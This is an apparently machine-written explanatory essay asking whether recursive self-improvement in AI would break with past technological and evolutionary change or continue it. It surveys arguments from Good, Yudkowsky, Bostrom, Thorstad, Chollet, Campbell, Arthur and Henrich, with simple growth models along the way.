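# Is recursive self-improvement in AI a singular break or a continuation of evolutionary and technological history?

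## What does each side claim about recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but it was mainly a theoretical subject until AI companies began using their own models to write software and run experiments.

Recursive self-improvement can work as a loop in which a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to produce new text and computer code, writes some of the code that a laboratory uses to train models. The new code makes training cheaper or lets the staff run more experiments in a week. The next model is more capable as a result, and it writes code for the one after it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the chain as AI₁ creating AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. Laboratories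 already run a version of this loop that includes people. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) that Claude, the model built by the company Anthropic, had written or co-written 80 percent of Anthropic's code as of May 2026, while human engineers still organised, directed and evaluated the larger efforts.

Any step of the loop can fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that better performance on general tasks may not help with the research activities that hold development back. A larger output of research may also not yield better systems. Evidence that AI assists research is therefore not yet evidence that the assistance grows from round to round, let alone that the process could sustain itself without people.

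An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point in time at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Suppose that capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each interval half the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit inside two years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real machine to do this, and thinks the usual belief is that the model stops fitting at some earlier point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, note that people also commonly use "Singularity" more loosely, for the outcome of any rapid take-off, including growth that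 never reaches infinity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve a different term, "intelligence explosion", for the strictly infinite case.

Variation and selective retention means producing many variants, then keeping and copying those that pass some test. Natural selection does this with organisms, and a research group does it when it tries a hundred training recipes and bases the next hundred on the best. The process doesn't require foresight, although foresight can improve the variants.

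### Two bundles of five claims

On the break view, RSI will be an exceptional and largely autonomous event, unlike earlier technological change. An AI system becomes good enough at AI design to improve itself, each improvement makes it a better designer, and progress becomes much faster than before. Eliezer Yudkowsky has done more than anyone to develop this position. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he observes that evolution builds only what brings an immediate advantage, whereas a designer can plan several new parts together as one coordinated upgrade. He adds that once an AI has any general intelligence, however primitive, it can use that intelligence to build more. In a December 2008 post, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for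 a sudden runaway, when it is turned on itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was the least likely outcome.

On the continuation view, RSI extends older processes of distributed innovation and selection, in which many people, firms or organisms produce variants and their successors build on the useful ones. Writing, printing and digital networks are the standard examples. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that such inventions let more contributors work in parallel and spare them from redoing what others have done. Progress can then accelerate if those savings outweigh the growing effort that each new advance requires. On this view, a model that writes training code is the latest tool in a long series. People who hold this view can still expect enormous change, since the older processes have transformed the planet.

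Each view bundles together answers to five questions.

| Question | Break view | Continuation view |
|---|---|---|
| Where does improvement happen? | Inside one system | Across many people, firms and machines |
| Who does the work? | Machines alone | People together with machines |
| How fast does it go? | It breaks the old trend | It carries the old trend on |
| By what mechanism? | Insight into one's own design | Trial and selection |
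| Are there precedents? | None that matter | Many, in biology and in culture |

The answers in a column usually occur together, but almost nothing requires them to. For example, where improvement happens is a separate question from who does it. If a thousand AI agents did all the research in a laboratory, no people would be involved, but the improvement would still happen across many systems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats RSI as a property of a whole research and development system, not of an isolated agent. Evidence that improvement is spread across many systems therefore doesn't show that people will keep their role in it.

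Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's ability to do research from its effect on the pace of progress. They call AI research *automatable* when AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI is enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. In their model, a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them. Acceleration could also become self-sustaining while people still do part of the research, provided that each gain in capability raises research output enough. Even if research became fully automatable, slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in it for a time.

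A fast pace of change also leaves open what is speeding up. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Digital minds running on ever faster hardware would do more thinking per calendar year, but they may not notice anything unusual, because their own experience would speed up at the same rate. They would not necessarily become more intelligent. Slower human observers would see the world change very quickly and would struggle to tell which kind of explosion had happened.

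The mechanism, I would have said if pressed for the weakest row of the table, is where the two columns overlap most.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that programs with a real capacity for self-improvement would begin "a rapid evolutionary process" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). That sounds like selection, but Minsky also described a machine that improves its model of itself, which is insight, and he thought the world would not be the same afterwards, which is a break. Engineering normally mixes selection and insight. Yampolskiy describes a system with enough scientific competence to "engineer and test its own replacement", where insight produces the candidates and testing is used to choose among them. The dispute is then over the proportions of insight and selection, meaning how many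 candidates a system must try before it finds a good one, and whether that number falls as the system improves.

Genewein and colleagues match three kinds of RSI to three kinds of human evolution. AI that improves the code and hardware designs of its successors corresponds to genetic evolution. AI that leaves behind papers, tools or data that save later effort corresponds to cultural evolution, and AI agents that divide up work correspond to the evolution of cooperation. They illustrate the need for cooperation with Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, whatever books he owned. These parallels seem to support the continuation view, but the comparison also gives a reason to doubt it, because a precedent for the kind of process is not a precedent for its speed. Human genes change slowly, whereas AI systems have rapid and fine-grained access to their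 own designs, so the genetic channel could matter far more for them than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

Several well-known positions combine claims from both sides. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil sees an age-old acceleration that ends in a singularity. The economist Robin Hanson, whose arguments with Yudkowsky are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), expects a speed-up that is sudden but spreads widely through the economy. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect a social explosion, produced by large numbers of people and AI agents together. *Can Intelligence Explode?* allows for another mixture, in which free agents compete for computing resources and evolutionary pressure makes them more intelligent.

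### How the term widened

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "recursive self-improvement" itself. Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's writing from 2001 onwards with making it popular. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a discussion site about AI and rationality, defines as a general intelligence that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rewrites. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky also required that the changes expand the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task.

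Yampolskiy turned this condition into a scale with three levels. The lowest is modification, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection without getting better at anything. The next is weak self-improvement, which tunes a program for its job but soon reaches diminishing returns. His example is an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it ran on its own source code, it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The highest level is recursive improvement, which requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and can replace its whole approach more than once. Inventing a faster type of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met this standard. He classed teams of human scientists and AI programs as "indirect" improvement, but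 added that this is not really self-improvement while the scientists themselves remain unenhanced.

Ord includes the case that Yampolskiy hesitated over. He uses RSI "very inclusively", for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. His definition covers AI that edits its own files and AI that builds an entirely new system, whether the gains explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the improvement process refers back to itself, and say that "recursive auto-improvement" would do just as well. By their definition, AI that prepares better training data for the next model is already taking part in RSI.

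The change in technology probably explains much of this. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* reflects an older expectation that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for systems designed for it. Laboratories went on to build neural networks. These networks' abilities lie mostly in numbers set during training, not in code that a program could read and rewrite, so the practical way to improve a model has been to train another one. A definition that required a system to rewrite itself would have excluded most of the activity that people wanted to discuss.

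Stricter definitions remain in use alongside the broad ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires a robot to revise the procedure by which it learns; learning to grasp objects and retaining the skill is not enough. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sets nearly the same requirement, that a lasting change must alter how the next improvement comes about. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) has a looser criterion, under which a forecasting agent qualifies if it changes its behaviour in response to past successes and failures and if the product of one round becomes the input to the next. *From Grind to Grasp* probably offers the most measurable criterion. It requires each system to help build a next one that either needs less work to achieve a similar further gain or achieves a bigger gain from the same resources, and this must continue from one system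 to the next.

Either side can support its view just by how it defines RSI. If RSI means any technology that contributes to its own improvement, then, as Cunningham and colleagues note, it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, and the continuation view is more or less true by definition. They contrast this with a narrower definition from Favaro and Clark, under which a technology must have fully automated the process of its own improvement. No earlier technology did that, so under this definition RSI has no precedent, as the break view claims. Neither definition implies anything about how fast AI will improve.

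In a public exchange in 2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in its systems, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reported the statement but called the potential for RSI distant. The two may differ only in how they define RSI. Both can accept that models write most of the code at leading companies and that engineers direct and check the work. In Ord's sense this is RSI with a large human share, so OpenAI is right. The article uses the term for systems that oversee, design and engineer their own improvements in a continuing loop, and by that definition its verdict is reasonable too. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* names two possible meanings, but neither covers this case, because even its "easy RSI" requires AI to replace human researchers, which is much more than Ord requires. Describing what the engineers still do would be more useful, because OpenAI and its critics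 could then debate the factual question of whether, and how soon, the engineers' share of the work will shrink to nothing.

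## Why might self-improving AI be a break with everything before it?

The case for a break starts at the point where human engineers have nothing left to contribute. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described that situation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was in favour of it: Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes up only a few sentences, which come down to this:

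1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence would explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

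The conclusion doesn't follow from step 4, though Good thought it unquestionable. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better still, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good describes, but none is ever more than 22 percent better than the first.

Good's argument for an explosion assumes, without saying so, that the designers' ability grows at least as fast as further improvements get harder to find. Some such condition has to hold for many rounds in a row, and most of the later dispute is about whether it would.

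### From von Neumann to seed AI

The idea of a threshold is older than Good's paper. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wondered how a machine could copy itself, given that machines normally make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and become more complex over generations. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs his answer, which is that there is a "critical size" of complexity. An automaton (a self-operating machine) below that size can build only something simpler than itself, so the line degenerates, while one above it can build others at least as complex, and the process can become explosive. He also concluded that a self-copying machine needs two parts, the working machine and a tape that carries its description.

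This threshold is weaker support for the break view than it first seems. Living things crossed it when they began to evolve greater complexity, so a machine that crossed it would be the second case.

The rapid evolutionary process that Minsky foresaw also had a threshold. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge added a date, predicting that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Can Intelligence Explode?* uses this prediction as its epigraph. The thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge's missed date does little to weaken Good's argument, which is about what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, not when someone will build one.

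Good's machine had to surpass every person at every intellectual task before the process could begin. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks far less is necessary. His seed AI needs only enough skill at AI design to start a series of improvements that doesn't level off, though he considers the minimum skill very uncertain. This requirement is easier to meet than Good's, but it makes the break view harder to test because nobody can say in advance which system would qualify.

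### The loop that people never closed

Yudkowsky set out his main argument that self-improving AI would be a break with the past in essays from 2008, the year he debated Robin Hanson online. He begins with natural selection, which produced brains very slowly. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of a hundred thousand. Brains then produced culture, which is much faster. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Culture also builds on itself, since farming, science and computers each made further discoveries easier.

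But people could never use these gains to enlarge their own brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic procedures by which the brain learns and reasons. Today's chip designers have essentially the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky allows a few partial exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution searches, and the scientific method, which changed how people think. He treats each as the start of a new epoch, but thinks that even science has had a shallow effect on thought compared with the design of the brain.

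An AI that could redesign its own reasoning would close that loop. The gains from each improvement would go into the system that looks for the next one. If Yudkowsky is right, historical growth curves are a poor guide to what follows, because they all come from periods when the system making the improvements stayed fixed.

Yudkowsky supports this with a case from economics. Economists had measured a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank abandoned that goal to lower unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that a measured regularity may not survive a change in the behaviour that produced it. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers make chips improve, so much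 faster engineers should make them improve faster. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why a chart showed the trend continuing unchanged past the point where a cheap computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain.

Yudkowsky uses human ancestry to support the premise that Good's argument still lacks. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, evolution should have needed far longer for each successive step, but it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so Yudkowsky infers that additional thinking kept bringing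 benefits.

This is his best evidence, and it is not very strong. He calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and accepts that the pressure to be intelligent probably increased over the period, which would hide some of the growing difficulty. He also thinks the difficulty of improving a mind almost certainly follows a different curve for engineering than for evolution. There is also a selection effect, because fossils can only be examined on planets where intelligence was not too hard to evolve.

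Software has other advantages that don't depend on the fossil record. Yampolskiy lists more than a dozen. For example, a program can work without sleep, anyone can copy it instantly, and its source code, unlike DNA, is quick to edit. Speed may matter too. Yudkowsky concludes that thought could run a million times faster than it does in the brain, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. But he ranks speed below better design, and extra copies lowest, because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work.

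Of these, access to one's own design looks weaker now than in 2008. A neural network is as easy to copy and edit as any other file, but editing it usefully requires knowing what the numbers in it do. Zhang and colleagues argue that complete self-improvement requires a system to have an adequate description of its own workings, the equivalent of von Neumann's tape. They find no evidence that current language models have one.

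### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the question to a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one point. Suppose a system at level 10 does all its own design work and supplies as many units of effort per month as its level. If gaining one more point at level 10 takes 5 units, the system gains 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points a month. Its later progress depends on how recalcitrance changes.

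| Cost of one more point | Monthly gain at level 10 | At level 20 | At level 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the level (5, 10, 20 units) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays the same (5 units) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Falls as the level rises (5, 2.5, 1.25 units) | 2 | 8 | 32 |

In the first row, the system keeps improving itself forever but never speeds up. In the second, it grows by a compound 20 percent a month. Only the third is an explosion in the strict sense, and with these figures the system's level would in theory become infinite after five months.

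Bostrom's model belongs in the third row. He assumes that computing capacity doubled every eighteen months while designers put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last, so each unit must have taken less effort to add. If the machine then supplies the effort, total effort rises while the effort needed per unit falls, and both changes speed up growth. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

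Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that the effort was not constant. Economists estimate that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept Moore's law going by enormously increasing labour and capital. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

That conclusion depends on the unit. A doubling did come to require about eighteen times as much research effort. But Bostrom's fraction uses the effort needed for one more unit, and the later doublings added far more transistors than the early ones, so the effort per additional transistor fell steeply. Yudkowsky had already noted in 2013 that Intel's research spending grew exponentially and its chips' computing power grew faster still. If research effort had grown as fast as the chips' computing power, as it might if the chips were doing the research, progress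 in hardware should have sped up.

Thorstad has a better objection to the same passage, which is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Bostrom's relation requires a unit of intelligence, and until there is one, the same history can go in any row of the table.

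Bostrom also suggests concrete ways recalcitrance might stay low. An AI might absorb a whole library or move to bigger hardware, or its designers might be one insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but sees no reason why such gains would continue for long; humanity as a whole already has the library's knowledge. He says the third just restates the hope it is supposed to support.

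### Does the next idea get harder to find?

Thorstad allows that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, leaving the harder ones. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher, so handing the work to machines would not remove it.

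The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the opposite assumption in 2010. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Given this thesis, he can prove the rest by induction, since if each AI designs a slightly more capable one, the result after enough generations is superintelligent. To support the thesis, he suggests that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to a gain of significantly more than 10 percent in the next generation. He says that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Turing was not so far above the average person in ability.

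Thorstad's answer is convincing. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and one early success can't show that gains will continue for many rounds. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer, so intelligence is not the same as design ability. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as a possible obstacle. But according to *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he thought a singularity would most likely be prevented by disinclination, meaning that those who could bring it about would choose not to.

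Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution has weaknesses, but it answers the fishing argument better than Turing does because it covers millions of years. Thorstad also allows for more progress than his title suggests, accepting that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A burst of fast progress that went some distance before slowing would be consistent with his view, and might still be the largest change anyone alive had seen.

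The AI researcher François Chollet also argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued first that a mind gets its abilities partly from its body, culture and tools, so a better brain alone would not get very far. His second argument was that science already builds on its own results, yet its progress has stayed roughly linear despite steadily growing effort.

Yudkowsky largely agrees about science. He describes himself as a cynic who suspects that, in many fields, exponentially greater investment yields about the same amount of progress each year. He attributes this to social factors that dilute the average contribution as more researchers join. Whatever the cause, the same kind of brain did all of that science, and his argument depends on the brain itself changing. So the linear record neither refutes nor supports him, especially since science may get harder about as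 fast as the workforce grows, a possibility he mentions and can't exclude.

The obvious reply to the point about surroundings is that access to a library would not make a chimpanzee a scientist, so brains matter a great deal. Yudkowsky himself treats it as a difficult question how much of the gap between the two species comes from individual cleverness and how much from the human ability to accumulate knowledge. Chollet's case is stronger if more of the gap comes from accumulation.

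### Bottlenecks, physics and computing power

A single slow step can limit the speed of an entire process. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a procedure can run faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations are obvious candidates for the slow part.

The usual reply is that an intelligent system would look for a way around bottlenecks. Yudkowsky expects it to begin with improvements that need no factory, such as better code or rented computers, because quick returns compound. A gain of 0.1 percent every hour, reinvested each time, comes to more than six-thousandfold over a year, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold at the end of that year. But he gives no reason to think that hourly gains would continue, so his argument explains why a system would try to avoid bottlenecks without showing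 that it could. Even with a tenfold limit, however, doing ten years of AI research in one would break the old trend, whether or not it became an explosion.

Growth also faces physical limits. Thorstad observes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that heat and the cost of new chip plants are already slowing progress. *Can Intelligence Explode?* accepts that physics probably rules out a mathematical singularity, but argues that today's computers are so far from the ultimate limits that reaching those limits would still transform the world. Such limits determine where growth must end, but not how fast it goes before then.

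Thorstad's last objection may be the most troublesome, because it rests on measurements. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, researchers found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

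AI can also improve without more computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a chess rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary processor at about a fifth of that speed. The improvement came from better methods, and an AI doing research would be looking for such methods. People found the ones in this case, though, and the example can't show how long there will be better ones to find.

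Thorstad thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who predict an explosion, since fast growth so often levels off. For example, a famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Yudkowsky responds that the other outcomes are claims too, and would look no more plausible if someone defended them at the same length. That is a fair reply to someone who predicts that progress will stop near the human level, which would need its own explanation. It is a weaker reply to someone who expects growth to slow at some unknown point, as most growth has.

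### The compiler that stops improving

Yampolskiy's optimizing compiler is the clearest example of self-application that soon stops producing gains. Running the compiler on its own code makes it faster but no better at finding improvements. It still has the same set of optimizations, so once it has applied them all to its own code, running it again brings no further improvement.

Defenders of the break view accept the compiler example but deny that it is recursive self-improvement in their sense. Yudkowsky calls it non-recursive optimization, because one component does the optimizing and another is optimized. A seed AI would have to invent optimizations it did not start with. The compiler therefore shows that not every program applied to itself will take off, but it leaves open what a program with some scientific ability would do.

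More ambitious attempts have not gone well either. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, records half a century of consistent failure to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely, and notes that sceptics had come to call this hope the "bootstrap fallacy". This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that such a process either stalls or keeps accelerating, and in 2013 he put every existing AI in the first group. Since his view allows for both outcomes, past failures are only weak evidence against it and can't count in its favour.

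Unlike compilers, language models can propose changes that nobody listed in advance. But so far, most of their self-improvement loops have also levelled off. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model that repeatedly revised its own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and others in which models without outside feedback often reasoned worse after trying to correct themselves. Even programs that rewrite parts of their own code still depend on tests that people devised.

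## In what sense does technology evolve?

A program that proposes changes to its own code and keeps those that pass a test is a case of variation and selective retention. The psychologist Donald Campbell set out that idea in 1960, as an account of how knowledge can grow beyond what anyone foresees, and he reprinted the core of it in his last paper, in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). He named three conditions:

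1. Something introduces variants.
2. A consistent test selects among them.
3. Something preserves the variants that pass and reproduces them.

Improvement needs variation, a consistent test, and a way to preserve the variants that succeed. Without variation, there is nothing to choose from. If the test favours long beaks in one generation and short ones in the next, the gains cancel out. If successful variants aren't preserved, each round has to start again without the earlier gains.

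Besides natural selection, Campbell's examples include trial-and-error learning and the immune system, which makes many kinds of antibody and then mass-produces the ones that happen to fit the invader. He treated biology as one group of cases among several, and he thought most people who compared science with evolution had copied too many biological details. In his sense, then, technology can evolve without having anything that corresponds to a gene or a species.

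The theory doesn't imply progress, though. Campbell noticed that it described the Appalachian churches where his grandfather and cousins worshipped just as well as it described physics. It also describes languages, although Portuguese suits Portugal no better than Romanian would. Selection improves things only by the criterion used to select them, which may be truth, usefulness or popularity.

### How blind is an inventor?

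Campbell called the variation "blind", and critics have objected to that word more than to anything else in the theory. He reasoned that an answer people could work out from what they already knew would add nothing new. A real gain has to go beyond what they can foresee, so the attempts that succeed are no better informed, when they are made, than the ones that fail.

A search can be blind without being random. A chemist who tests a shelf of compounds in alphabetical order, for example, is searching blindly but systematically. Dean Keith Simonton, the main advocate in psychology of blind-variation and selective-retention theory, at first treated "blind" and "random" as equivalent and called the theory Darwinian. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) describes both as mistakes that drew much of the criticism of the theory.

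The same article defines blindness as a matter of degree. It uses *v* for how much a person knows in advance about whether an idea will work, from 0 (ignorance) to 1 (certainty), so a lower *v* means a blinder attempt. To measure creativity, it adds two more quantities between 0 and 1, where *p* is the chance that the idea comes to mind at once and *u* is how useful it turns out to be.

$$c = (1-p) \times u \times (1-v)$$

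A non-obvious idea (*p* = 0.1) that works well (*u* = 0.9) and began as an educated guess (*v* = 0.5) scores about 0.41. Solving an equation with a standard formula scores zero, because the outcome was never in doubt. Nobody can measure *v* precisely for a past invention, but the definition at least treats inventors' blindness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing.

Thomas Edison's work on the electric lamp in the late 1870s involved both foresight and blindness. To light a whole district with copper mains thin enough to be affordable, he needed lamps that drew little current, which required filaments with high electrical resistance. He could work out these requirements from known laws, but not which material would meet them.

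- **The variants** were platinum wire, carbonised thread, carbonised paper and a great many plant fibres.
- **The test** was to pass a current through each one inside an evacuated bulb. A filament had to meet several requirements at once, and candidates often failed at least one of them, such as durability.
- **What Edison kept** was carbonised bamboo, which went into commercial lamps in the 1880s. Later manufacturers replaced the bamboo, eventually with tungsten, but kept the glass bulb and the screw base.

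The search also extended well beyond one laboratory. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) report in *Innovation in the collective brain* that at least 22 people had invented incandescent lamps before Edison and his British rival Joseph Swan.

Critics reply that Edison, unlike a mutation, had a goal and expert knowledge. Campbell answered that the knowledge that lets an expert skip hopeless candidates itself comes from earlier trials. Georg Ohm, for example, found the law that Edison relied on by experimenting with wires. Campbell also argued that experts who use such knowledge still rely on some trial and error, but in thought or on paper instead of in the world.

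Both answers seem right, but they settle less than Campbell's defenders sometimes suggest. A designer with stored knowledge can skip most of the candidates and therefore work far faster than natural selection, wherever that knowledge came from. Yudkowsky's contrast between evolution and a designer who plans ahead still holds if Campbell's theory is right. An AI with a much higher *v* than any engineer would still be doing what Campbell described, but with far fewer failures.

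### Where the variants come from

Campbell's conditions require a source of variants but leave it largely unexplained. In his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, the economist W. Brian Arthur tried to explain it by arguing that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. A jet engine contains a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Each of these is a technology with parts of its own, and so on down to parts that use some natural effect, such as the way a hot wire glows. Every new device can become a component of later ones, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of devices. Ten components make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

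Arthur and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, tried this in a computer model. They started with one simple logic gate, joined parts at random, and kept the circuits that met some need on a list. The model eventually produced circuits that could add numbers. When they took the simpler needs off the list, the complicated circuits did not appear, because the intermediate circuits no longer met a need and so were not kept.

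Arthur did not consider himself a Darwinian about invention. He pointed out that no series of small changes to a piston engine produces a jet engine, and he thought a theory of technology most needed to explain abrupt novelties of this kind. On his account, what machines do can change suddenly even when every part of them has a long ancestry, which makes it harder to use that ancestry as evidence that future change will be gradual.

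Campbell's three conditions don't require separate lineages, so technology can meet them even though ideas cross from one line to another all the time. People often object that this crossing makes technology unlike living species, which mostly stay separate once they have split. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite studies of portable radios and bicycles that applied biologists' methods for reconstructing family trees and found components recombining across designs. Mixing also doesn't have to dilute what is mixed. A clock radio contains a whole clock and a whole radio, not the average of the two. Recombination does rule out a neat family tree for technology, along with any argument that depends on one.

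### Invention without the lone inventor

If inventions combine what is already available, people with access to the same materials should sometimes arrive at the same invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Muthukrishna and Henrich mention hundreds of cases. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers on the history of life, and after travelling widely among islands.

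Such a list can't show how common these coincidences are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. But the inventions on it would have appeared without much delay even if one of their inventors had died young.

The list is also evidence against the idea that inventors vary things at random, since random changes would seldom lead two people to the same invention in the same decade. Solutions can look alike because they have to pass the same test. Campbell observed that sharks and killer whales have similar shapes, despite their very different ancestry, because both have to move fast through water. But a common test doesn't explain why inventions turn up at the same time, which is better explained by inventors having the same ingredients to work with.

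Muthukrishna and Henrich go further and treat a whole society as a "collective brain", in which people act roughly like neurons. Innovations come from luck, recombination and small improvements, and people can pass on a technique without understanding why it works. Individual skill still matters. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it accidentally touched a hot stove, but he recognised what he had seen because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems.

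On their account, three things set the rate of innovation. The first is sociality, meaning how many people someone can learn from and how well connected those people are. The second is transmission fidelity, meaning how much of a skill survives being passed on, which writing and teaching improve. The third is variance, meaning how much people differ in what they take from the same lesson.

A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how these fit together. Suppose that every learner copies the most skilled person alive. Copying is usually imperfect, so learners end up on average α below that person's skill. They also differ from one another, by an amount that β measures. With the skewed distribution Henrich chose, the best of *N* learners can be expected to exceed the average by β times the natural logarithm of *N*. From one generation to the next, the top skill therefore changes by

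$$\Delta = \beta \ln N - \alpha$$

With α = 7 and β = 1, a population of 4,000 gains about 1.3 units of skill per generation, while one of 400 loses about 1 unit. The break-even point is near 1,100 people. Doubling the population adds only 0.7 units, and reducing copying losses by one unit has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. In the model, a group therefore needs more people, better copying or more variety to sustain a skill that is harder to learn.

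### Bigger groups and the Tasmanian case

In 2013, Maxime Derex, a biologist then at the University of Montpellier, and his colleagues tested how group size affects tool design. They put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried over 15 rounds to draw one in a computer game. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that the larger groups developed more effective designs, and that members copied whatever worked best.

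But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The experiment is weak evidence, since two teams drew opposite conclusions from it.

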